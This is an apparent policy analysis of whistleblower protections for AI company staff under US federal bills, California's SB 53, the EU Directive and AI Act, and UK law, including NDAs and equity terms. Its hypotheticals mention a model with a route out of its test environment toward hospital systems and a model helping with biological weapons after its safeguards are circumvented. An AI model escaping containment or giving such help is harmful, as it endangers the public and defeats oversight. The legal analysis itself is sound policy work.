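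For these reports, the bill requires an employee to reasonably believe that she is reporting a violation or a vulnerability, which is close to the "reasonable cause" that SB 53 requires. This is a little stricter than the good-faith test that Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

Some of the bill's supporters object to the phrase about failing "to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find no precedent for it in federal whistleblower law and would delete it. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The reasonable-belief test softens this burden, since she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate.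 But if she is the only person at the company who knows about the danger, the company has not yet failed to respond to it, and its lawyers could argue that her first warning to her manager did not concern an AI violation.

The engineer who found a way out of the test environment would be better protected under this bill than under California's law. Her job title, her status as a contractor and the exact number of expected casualties would no longer matter, so once her managers had refused to delay the test, she would be protected if she warned the Attorney General about the hospitals. Protection would remain doubtful in the $20 million case, because damage to other companies' data may not endanger public safety. The bill would still not protect a call to the hosting company in either case.

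### A claim from filing to judgment

Under the Senate bill, a dismissed whistleblower must complain to the Secretary of Labor before she can go to court. The complaint follows a procedure known as AIR21, which Congress created for airline workers in 2000 and which allows 90 days to file. If a company dismisses a tester on 1 March, shortly after she has told a congressional committee about a danger it was ignoring, her deadline is 30 May.

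The Labor Department notifies the company and anyone else she has named. At this stage she only has to make an initial showing that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning it played some part, even alongside other reasons. Suspicious timing may be enough. The department then investigates unless the company can show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe her, it can issue a preliminary order returning her to her job while the company contests the finding.

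Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The tester now has to prove that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. If she does, the company loses unless it proves, again by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. She does not have to prove that her managers meant to punish her. The Supreme Court settled this in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same test. The losing side can take the department's final decision to a federal court of appeals.

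A dismissal at OpenAI shows why the company's burden of proof matters. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. If the bill had been law and her objection had qualified for protection, the timing would have helped her show that the objection contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have needed strong evidence that it would have dismissed her for the alleged discrimination alone.

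If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, the tester can sue in a federal district court and have a jury, provided she did not cause the delay in bad faith. The bill expressly applies the AIR21 burdens of proof to complaints before the department but not to lawsuits, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley applies them to both. Gitau and colleagues rate the burden-shifting rule as best practice without drawing this distinction. A court might well apply the same rule to lawsuits, but a company would have reason to argue for one that is harder for the tester to meet.

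The time limits for a lawsuit look generous but are poorly drafted. A whistleblower may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the relevant facts, and never after ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates. Read literally, the text bars a suit once either date has passed, so the earlier one would apply and the ten-year limit would have no purpose. For most people this question matters less than the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint, because someone who misses it will normally have no complaint to take to court.

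If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal and expert fees. A tester with a cash salary of $250,000 who was out of work for two years and had no other earnings to deduct would receive $1 million in back pay before interest. The department or the court may add any other appropriate remedy. The bill is less clear about her shares.

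No contract could take these rights away. An employer could not rely on a clause that required an employee to go to arbitration or mediation first, and an NDA would not defeat her claim. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommended this kind of ban because a fairly standard NDA might otherwise weaken the law, even if the company did not intend to silence anyone.

The remedies still leave some employees exposed. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so if they are dismissed, they can lose the right to stay long before a judge hears the case. Gitau and colleagues propose giving an employee who makes a credible showing of retaliation work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. They would also let a court stop suspected retaliation at an early stage. AIR21's preliminary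 reinstatement would help, but only after the department has investigated.

The bill sets no fine for companies that retaliate. Gitau and colleagues suggest a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and prison sentences for managers who retaliate deliberately. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine per violation would be $100 million, ten thousand times the maximum LawAI gives for California. Prison sentences would be harder to justify in a new statute whose central terms no court has interpreted. A manager who honestly misjudged whether a report was legally protected could face a criminal investigation, even if he were eventually cleared because he lacked the required intent.

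### The defence bill

Grassley and Coons chose the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, because Congress passes one every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe the June 2026 amendment as nearly identical to the Senate bill and as that bill's best chance of reaching a vote. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

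The defence bill moved slowly in the Senate. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. This suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version. If so, the amendment would probably have had to enter the bill through negotiations between the chambers.

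The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December 2026 and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a text the two chambers have negotiated. It includes forestry and water resources acts as well as military provisions, but it is unconfirmed whether it includes the whistleblower amendment. The amendment's last confirmed status is from 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues described it as introduced but awaiting a vote. If Congress does not enact the protections before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

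### The Great American AI Act and state law

Obernolte wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It is a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, so it may still change before it is introduced. Section 113 copies most of the Senate bill. The same people could report to the same recipients, complain to the Labor Department and recover double back pay, and no contract could waive their rights. However, the draft defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. It leaves out security vulnerabilities and failures to respond to a danger, although Obernolte had sponsored the House companion to the Senate bill a year earlier.

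Section 113 may restore much of what he took out, because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the statute that covers federal employees. Those paragraphs protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, reports of a breach of any law, and refusals to obey an order that would break the law. If a court extended those categories to private AI staff, the draft would be broader than the Senate bill in some respects. An employee could report a danger regardless of how her company had responded, and a breach of state law might count too. But a court could instead decide that disclosures "under" that statute are only those made by the federal employees it covers, so an employee deciding whether to speak could not safely rely on the broader reading.

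The rest of the draft would add federal requirements, and staff could report violations of them. Large frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors, give them unredacted records on request and submit a report to the government after each audit. An employee who saw her managers hide test results from an auditor could report that as a breach of federal law, even if she could not show that the results revealed a danger.

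In return for these federal rules, the draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, from choosing the training objectives to deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws of general application, common-law remedies, and rules about what happens during or after deployment. This pre-emption of state law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

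New York's general whistleblower law and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code should therefore survive. It is less clear whether SB 53's own whistleblower sections would, because they apply only to companies that develop frontier models but regulate how those companies treat their staff, not how they train models.

Employees in California could also lose protection indirectly. If the draft displaced some of SB 53's safety duties, an employee who reported her company for ignoring them might no longer be reporting a violation. The draft's federal transparency and audit duties would fill part of that gap, since section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. But the audit duties would expire after three years, whereas section 113 has no expiry date.

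The Senate bill has no pre-emption clause, so employees could probably use it alongside state law. Luskin notes that a week after Grassley introduced his bill, the House passed a budget measure that would have barred states from regulating AI, but the Senate later removed that provision. She expects officials to rely more on whistleblowers if governments regulate the industry less, because they would have fewer other ways to learn what companies are doing.

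### Danger or illegality

The main difference between the Senate bill and the plain wording of Obernolte's draft is whether an employee's report must concern a violation of law to be protected. Requiring a violation has advantages. The employee can compare what she has seen with a written requirement, and her employer knows in advance which reports are protected. The agency that receives the report also usually has the power to act on it, whereas an official who receives a report of a lawful danger may agree with the employee but be unable to do anything.

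LawAI gives an example of how a rule that protects only reports of illegal conduct can fail. Safety testing shows that a model can give extremely effective help with making a biological weapon after some effort to get round its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester wants to tell the government. Unless the release breaks a law, the rule does not protect her, although the government would plainly want to know.

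The usual objection to a danger standard is that it is vague. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the words "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This is a good answer to the concern that the phrase would protect every passing worry, but it helps less with the hardest AI cases. The precedents come largely from government employment, and they give judges little guidance on how to treat a model that behaved dangerously in 3 of 1,000 tests, or how specific a warning can be when nobody knows who might misuse the model.

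Luskin proposes an intermediate rule that would also let an employee report that her company had failed to follow its own safety procedures. She thinks this would have covered the complaints that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. A breach of procedure is easier to prove than a danger, and the employee would not have to forecast any harm. But a company could reduce its exposure by writing vaguer procedures. Lawmakers could limit that by requiring certain procedures, as California does for the frameworks that large developers publish.

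### Unpaid testers and academics

All three proposals leave out people the company does not pay, including volunteers who probe a model for faults, academics with special access, and many staff of outside evaluation organisations. Gitau and colleagues describe a researcher whose organisation tests a model before release through an unpaid partnership with the developer. She might see that the developer published only the flattering results, or designed a test bound to understate the model's abilities. The Senate bill forbids her employer from punishing her, but the developer, which is not her employer, could still cut off her access.

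Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone given access under a written agreement to a non-public AI system or to safety information about one. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that the act also covered employees of a public company's contractors. AI legislation could avoid a similar delay by covering evaluators from the start.

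Even so, the Senate bill would need more than a new definition. Its remedies of reinstatement and double back pay would not help an unpaid academic, who has no job to return to and no lost pay. She would want a court to restore her access, which interferes more with a company's control over its systems than an award of money does. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company can fairly cut off someone who breaks its terms of service, but they worry that it may use those terms as a pretext once a tester finds something inconvenient. A court would have to decide which had happened.

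The written-agreement test is a reasonable compromise. It would cover evaluators the company had chosen to trust, without obliging the company to keep serving anyone who opened an account and later claimed to be researching safety. It would leave out independent academics who test public models without an agreement. Gitau and colleagues would also let the evaluators it covers go directly to court when the Labor Department is the wrong place for their complaint.

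### Violations of state law

The Senate bill protects reports of federal violations only, although most of the new rules for frontier developers come from the states. A researcher who told officials that her company had broken SB 53 would have no federal claim unless the breach also amounted to a failure to respond to a danger. Gitau and colleagues call this perverse, since the federal law would protect less than some state laws already do. They would extend the bill to violations of state AI laws and allow reports to state regulators. They note that the statute for federal employees protects reports of a breach of "any law", without distinguishing between state and federal law.

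They concede that their change would complicate legal doctrine. A federal judge would have to decide whether an employee had reasonably understood a new state statute that the state's courts might not yet have interpreted. Some of the change would also duplicate the protection that section 1102.5 already gives employees in California, though a federal right would add double back pay and cover contractors.

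A more basic disagreement concerns uniformity. LawAI wants federal law partly because it would apply consistently wherever companies are based. If federal protection depended on state rules, two engineers could report the same act from different states and only one be protected. The Senate bill's danger standard would protect both if the act was dangerous enough, regardless of state law.

### Whether AI needs its own statute

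Opposition to whistleblower laws for AI has been mild. Before SB 53 passed, LawAI observed that such laws had proved less controversial than expected, even among industry figures who usually resist regulation. The arguments against a special federal statute therefore come mostly from concerns people have raised about similar laws and from the bill's breadth.

One concern is that the federal bills would partly duplicate state law. LawAI supports new legislation but calls California's existing statute robust, and thinks most people working on frontier models are entitled to its protection. An employee in San Francisco who reports a crime can already sue for retaliation, so a federal law would only add another procedure. The overlap is much smaller for employees who report a danger that breaks no law, or who work in states with weaker protections. LawAI adds that even a lawyer often can't predict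 whether judge-made law will protect an employee. A clear statute might also encourage employees who don't know they already have rights, for instance if they read about the statute in the news.

A company might worry more about opportunistic claims. An engineer who expects a bad review could send her manager a vague warning about safety, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence to justify dismissing her. According to Gandhi, companies had a similar fear about SB 53. Gitau and colleagues would strengthen the employee's position further by presuming, as California already does, that any penalty within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

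The bill has some defences against this. The engineer's belief must be reasonable, the danger must be substantial and specific, and a company that recorded her poor performance before the warning should be able to prove its case. AIR21 also lets the Labor Department make an employee pay up to $1,000 towards the company's legal fees if her complaint was frivolous, but that would hardly deter a well-paid engineer. The early dismissals under Sarbanes-Oxley show that the department was willing to reject complaints, but they do not settle how common weak claims are, because Grassley and the act's other author, Senator Patrick Leahy, blamed the department's narrow reading of their law. The 90-day presumption would make opportunism easier, and the bill is probably better without it until there is some experience of how employees use the basic right.

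The cost of litigation is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A company that loses must pay the employee's lawyers as well as its own, and it can't insist on arbitration, which is usually private and often cheaper. Gitau and colleagues reply that a payout of $600,000 is trivial for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But the bill has no minimum company size, so it would also apply to a start-up with five employees, which a single case could ruin. Obernolte's draft applies its frontier rules only to developers with revenue above $50 million but sets no such minimum for whistleblower claims. Congress could add one, but the law would then exclude small companies that build something dangerous.

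Luskin defends a separate law for AI on the grounds that Congress has usually protected whistleblowers through separate laws. It protected nuclear workers in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airline staff in 2000 and people who report securities fraud in 2010. Each statute dealt with an industry or employer about which the government needed inside information. This approach is also why American protection has so many gaps. A general law modelled on New York's would cover AI without having to define it, and would protect workers in the next industry too. But it would affect every employer in the country, so an AI statute is probably easier to pass.

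She also cites the Justice Department's recoveries from civil fraud. Between 1987 and 2023, nearly $53 billion, about 70% of the total, came from cases that began with whistleblowers. Those whistleblowers could claim a share of the money recovered, which the AI bills do not offer. The figures are therefore evidence of how useful insiders can be to investigators, but they don't establish how many would come forward if they were offered only protection.

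LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline for reports about AI, so that employees know where to go and the office can learn to handle trade secrets safely. None of the proposals creates one. Obernolte's draft would set up a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department and send it the auditors' reports, but would not make the Center responsible for reports from employees. An engineer with an urgent technical warning would have to choose among federal agencies and 535 members of Congress, most of whom could not assess the warning.

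She would also have no protection if she gave up on official channels and went to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if those channels have failed, if using them would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious, with an exception for classified information. They acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, though some other countries already protect people who do so when a danger is imminent.

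## How the European Union and the United Kingdom protect AI staff who report

The European Union and the United Kingdom both have general whistleblower laws, so an engineer in Paris or London does not need a statute written for AI companies to be protected. The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards that member states had to write into national law by December 2021, and they may go further. The Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, while British law also protects warnings of danger where nobody has broken a rule.

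### How a report proceeds under the Directive

The Directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers and unpaid trainees who learned of a breach through work. It also protects former staff, job applicants and people who work for a supplier, as well as the reporter's colleagues and relatives and any organisation she works for. If a tester at an outside evaluation organisation reports a developer, the developer may not retaliate by cancelling the organisation's contract. Cutting off an unpaid tester's access to a model, which the American federal bills do not cover, would probably count as retaliation too, because the Directive's definition includes any work-related act that causes unjustified harm.

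The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. She may report a suspicion, a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to hide one. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. For example, a company might commit such a breach by designing a required safety test so that a dangerous ability does not show up.

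Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a worker's report within seven days. An impartial person or department must then follow it up and tell the worker, within three months of the acknowledgement, what the company has done or plans to do and why. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer's small European subsidiary may have no channel, although member states can require smaller companies to set one up.

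She can also go straight to a national authority. Governments must encourage staff to report internally first where that would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but they can't make protection depend on it. The authority has the same seven days to acknowledge her report, and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected if she is later identified.

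The Directive protects a worker who goes public if at least one of two conditions is met. The first is that she has already reported to an authority, directly or after trying her employer, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit. The second is that she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because officials are colluding with the company. This is close to the rule that Gitau and colleagues proposed for the United States and admitted would be unprecedented there.

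If an employee says she was punished for reporting, the employer carries most of the burden of proof. She must show that she made the report and was then treated badly, for example by being given a poor performance review. The court then presumes that the review was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the review.

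An NDA does not make a whistleblower liable if she reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach, even if it included trade secrets. She is not immune if she committed a separate crime to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't enforce a clause that sends future disputes to arbitration. National law must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

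### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). According to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu, this explicit protection applies from 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee had to show that the breach fell under an area the Directive already listed, such as product safety, privacy or network security.

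The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU regulation, amended the act but does not appear to have changed Article 87. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the regulation also kept an exclusion for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

Reports about frontier models can go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office opened a secure channel for these reports at the end of November 2025, as Pingen (2026) describes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and can attach documents. The Directive protects people who report to an EU body in the same way as those who report to a national authority. CADE's *European Commission introduces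 new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes two separate channels, a complaint form open to any person or organisation and a channel for businesses that build on another company's model.

The EU's AI whistleblower tool opened about eight months before the legal protection began. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged this gap and stressed that encryption would hide users' identities. Encryption helps only if a report's contents don't reveal who wrote it, and a document that only five people have seen may well reveal that.

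### The code of practice

Developers can also commit voluntarily not to retaliate. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet their safety and security duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Its Measure 8.3 calls on signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples of how to do so. *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's review of how AI companies treat whistleblowers, quotes one example, which is to inform workers every year of the company's whistleblower protection policy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions another, which is to let staff challenge decisions internally.

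The code also gives, as an example of good culture, not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. This goes further than the Directive, because it covers workers who describe a risk without identifying a breach. But the code is voluntary and this is only an example, so a dismissed engineer could not sue on it alone. She could tell the AI Office that her employer was ignoring a code it had signed, which might embarrass the company or lead to closer supervision.

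### When the danger breaks no rule

Whether the Directive protects a warning about a dangerous act depends largely on what the AI Act requires of developers. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Inadequate cybersecurity violates the Act, so she would not have to find another law that it broke, as she would in many American states.

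Because these duties are so general, many dangers count as breaches. LawAI's imagined tester, who finds that a model gives effective help with a biological weapon, could report that her company had failed to reduce a systemic risk. She could do so without forecasting 50 casualties, but she would need grounds to think the company's precautions were inadequate. Gitau and colleagues saw much the same difficulty in the Senate bill's phrase about failing "to appropriately respond".

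The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that a law should allow for "all possible risks" instead of listing the kinds that staff may report, as SB 53 does. Some EU countries come closer to this than the Directive requires. French law protects reports of a threat to the general interest, and Irish law protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered.

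Suppose the engineer who found a way out of the test environment works in a country that adopted only the Directive's minimum. If the model is already on sale in Europe, she has a good argument that testing it with an open route to hospital systems breaches the duty to reduce systemic risk. The argument is weaker if she instead expects $20 million of damage to one hosting company, because a loss of that size may not be systemic.

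Her position is much less certain if the model is an unreleased prototype. The exclusion for purely scientific models probably would not apply, since the company means to sell the model. But Article 2(8) of the AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the company would say that this covers Monday's test. She could answer that Article 55 covers risks arising from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted, and that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The company has a fair reply to the second point, because the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for this model to leave the laboratory.

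The Directive requires only that she have reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within its scope, so a court might protect her even if it later decided that the act did not apply to the prototype. She would still be risking her job on an unsettled question of law.

She also has little time, and an authority that receives her report on Thursday need not acknowledge it before Monday. She can publish a warning if she reasonably believes that there is a breach and that the danger is imminent. The Directive does not clearly protect a private call to the hosting company, because the call is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. A public warning might therefore be safer for her than a call to the only company that can fix the security flaw, but it could also show attackers where the flaw is.

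### British law and its missing AI regulator

Britain's rules date from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing. rradar's *What is whistleblowing?* lists crimes, failures to comply with a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage and cover-ups of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment, effective 6 April 2026.

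The health and safety category matters most for AI. HSE's *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says this category covers information that points to past, present or likely future danger to the health or safety of "any individual". There is no casualty threshold, the worker does not have to identify a broken rule, and it does not matter whether the model is on the market. The legal test is whether people are endangered, so exposing hospital patients to a 5% chance of serious injury arguably meets it already, even if a company argues that a 5% chance of disaster is not "likely".

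The engineer's warning about hospitals should therefore qualify if she works in London. If she expected only financial damage, she would have to identify a crime the company was likely to commit or a legal obligation it was likely to breach, perhaps its duty not to damage other people's property through negligence.

In Britain, a worker's protection depends on whom she tells. She can tell her employer, a lawyer from whom she is seeking advice, or a "prescribed person", which is an official or body that the government has listed to hear reports on particular subjects. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* explains that if she tells a prescribed person, she must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's remit and that what she discloses is "substantially true".

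No AI body appears to be on the list. *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, by Harris, Morris and colleagues, summarises their review for the government, which found no specific prescribed person for the technology sector. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand a warning about a frontier model, but it is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. Ministers do update the list. In May 2025, for example, the Department for Business and Trade (2025) added the Treasury for reports about financial sanctions. For now the engineer could try the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with dangers to the public from work activities, although its inspectors may have little experience of software test environments.

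British law also protects some disclosures to other people, including journalists, on stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances and not act for personal gain. She must also have a recognised reason for going outside the usual channels, such as that she has already told her employer, or that no prescribed person exists and she expects her employer to destroy the evidence. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", she needs no such reason. A call to the hosting company about a threat to hospital patients could well meet that test, especially as a tribunal must consider who received the information. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bills would protect that call.

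Winning a claim is difficult. Under the Employment Rights Act, an employee who says her employer dismissed her for whistleblowing succeeds only if her disclosure was the sole or main reason, whereas under the American bills it would be enough that the disclosure contributed. According to Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, only about 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed in employment tribunals, and claimants' legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. The 4% probably understates how many claimants get something, since many employment disputes end in a settlement.

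### Reform proposals in 2026

The government opened a consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), on 12 October, and it closes on 8 January 2027. One question is whether the existing categories of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks. Osborne Clarke summarises the other main ideas:

- a legal duty on employers, possibly those with 50 or more employees, to maintain whistleblowing procedures and follow up disclosures;
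- an end to the "substantially true" test for reports to prescribed persons;
- protection for more groups of people, and an explicit right to make disclosures to trade unions;
- 14 days instead of seven for a dismissed employee to seek interim relief, an order that can keep her contract running until the tribunal decides.

These options are not yet policy. The government expects to respond in 2027 and has set no date for new law. It also supports paying rewards for information about serious fraud, bribery and corruption, but someone who warned about a dangerous model would qualify for a reward under that scheme only if the warning also exposed such a crime. A change already in effect gives most employment claimants six months, instead of three, to go to a tribunal over events from 1 October 2026.

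Dropping the "substantially true" test would help AI staff, who often have to report before anyone can be sure what a model will do. Ministers could also give them an expert body to report to by adding the AI Security Institute to the list, but the institute might not welcome the role because it depends on companies' cooperation for early access to their models. Campaigners want more than amendments. The charity Protect published an open letter calling for bold reform, and wrote in its introduction to the letter that the law had "repeatedly failed those it was meant to protect".

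The UK could also widen what staff can report by regulating AI companies. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in 2026 that the government would consider making developers test models before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Under such a rule, an employee could report a skipped test as a failure to comply with a legal obligation, without having to show that it endangered anyone.

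### Working in London or Zurich for an American company

An engineer who ordinarily works in London has British whistleblower rights even if her employer is American and Californian law governs her contract. The Employment Rights Act also covers disclosures about breaches of foreign law. If she reasonably believes that her company is violating SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, and that disclosure is in the public interest, she is protected if she tells her manager. Telling California's Attorney General is riskier, because that office is not a prescribed person in Britain and she would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosure. She can't rely on American law instead, because US courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and it is doubtful that SB 53 protects staff who live and work abroad.

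Similarly, a contract that chooses American law can't remove the mandatory protections of the EU country where an employee normally works, and the Directive forbids employers from making staff waive their rights.

An engineer in Zurich, where several American developers have research offices, may have a breach of the AI Act to report, because the Act can apply to her company if it sells its models in the EU. But Switzerland is not in the EU, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, she is protected only if EU law governs her working relationship. Swiss law normally governs it, and Switzerland has no whistleblower statute for private companies, since its parliament rejected one in 2020. Swiss courts generally expect an employee to go to her employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. If the company dismisses her abusively, she can win up to six months'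 pay but usually can't get her job back. She could still send her evidence to the AI Office, but her main protection would be the anonymity of its reporting tool.

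## Contracts and equity that discourage speaking

Whistleblower laws take effect once someone has reported something. Many people at frontier AI companies may never report anything, because a contract they have signed or shares they are waiting to sell give them a reason to keep quiet. This can happen without the company dismissing anyone or even learning that an employee had something to report.

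### What the usual terms do

A broad NDA covers almost everything an employee learns at work. If she takes a training method to a competitor, the company can ask a court to stop her without proving that the method is a trade secret. She also risks damages and a large legal bill. In *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, two specialists said that even the cost of asking a lawyer what an NDA allows may deter people from reporting. American law stops NDAs from blocking reports to some officials, and Britain's Employment Rights Act voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure. But in most American cases, an NDA can stop her from showing confidential documents to a newspaper.

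A non-disparagement clause protects the company's reputation. Almost any remark about safety might breach it, so an employee can't easily judge her risk. In California, such a clause in a separation agreement cannot stop a former employee from discussing conduct at work that she has reason to believe is unlawful, and the employer must give her at least five business days to consult a lawyer. This exception does not cover discussing a reckless decision that broke no law.

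A company with a right to cancel vested equity can do so without going to court, and the former employee then has to sue to get the shares back. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Over four years, an engineer on that package would earn roughly $1 million to $1.3 million in shares, before any change in their price. Whether she could recover them if they were cancelled would depend mostly on the share plan. A company can't take her property without a contractual right, but some plans let it cancel or buy back shares in certain circumstances, and she agreed to the plan when she accepted the shares.

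Excluding her from tender offers is less conspicuous because she keeps every share, and the company may not need a special clause to do it. Few laws address this. A general ban on retaliation might cover it if she had made a protected disclosure, but probably not if she had only refused to sign an exit agreement.

A non-compete clause bars a departing researcher from working for a rival for a fixed time. A long notice period has much the same effect if the company pays her to stay at home, which is known in Britain as garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some staff in Britain under paid non-competes of up to a year. The delay helps the company because her knowledge has time to go out of date before she joins a rival. She can lose a year's work in a fast-moving field, and the payments give her a reason not to annoy her old employer. During garden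 leave she is still an employee, so she keeps both her whistleblower rights and her duty of loyalty. By the time she can speak without risking her income, her knowledge of the safety of the company's models may be out of date.

English courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In late 2025 the British government consulted on limiting or banning non-competes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, tried to ban nearly all of them in 2024, but a federal court struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. California has refused to enforce most non-competes since the nineteenth century. Companies kept writing them, so in 2024 the state made it unlawful to put one in an employment contract or try to enforce it.

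### Void clauses and unlawful ones

California changed its law because a contract clause can deter people from speaking even if it is unenforceable. Suppose a tester's contract requires the company's consent before she speaks to any authority. If the law merely makes that term void, a court will refuse to enforce it, but only after she has spoken and the company has sued. If she believes the contract and says nothing, the company gets what it wanted without facing a penalty. If the law also bans companies from using such a term, an agency can penalise the company simply for including it.

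The main American model is Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any person from impeding direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, for example by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It makes an exception for some information about lawyers' work for their clients. Because the rule applies to any person, it binds private companies as well as listed ones.

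The SEC has applied the rule to terms that do not explicitly forbid reporting. The National Law Review (2023) describes an employer that gave departing staff separation pay only if they stated that they had not filed a complaint against it with any federal agency. An employee who had already gone to the SEC would have had to lie, reveal her report or give up the money.

The largest penalty under the rule concerned agreements with customers, not employees. *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (SEC, 2024) reports that from 2020 to 2023 the bank's securities business asked retail clients to sign a confidentiality agreement when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreement let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. GAO counts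 32 SEC cases about impeding whistleblowers between 2011 and November 2024, including a record 11 in fiscal year 2024. The SEC brought only five retaliation cases in the same period, perhaps because it is easier to prove what a contract says than why a manager dismissed someone.

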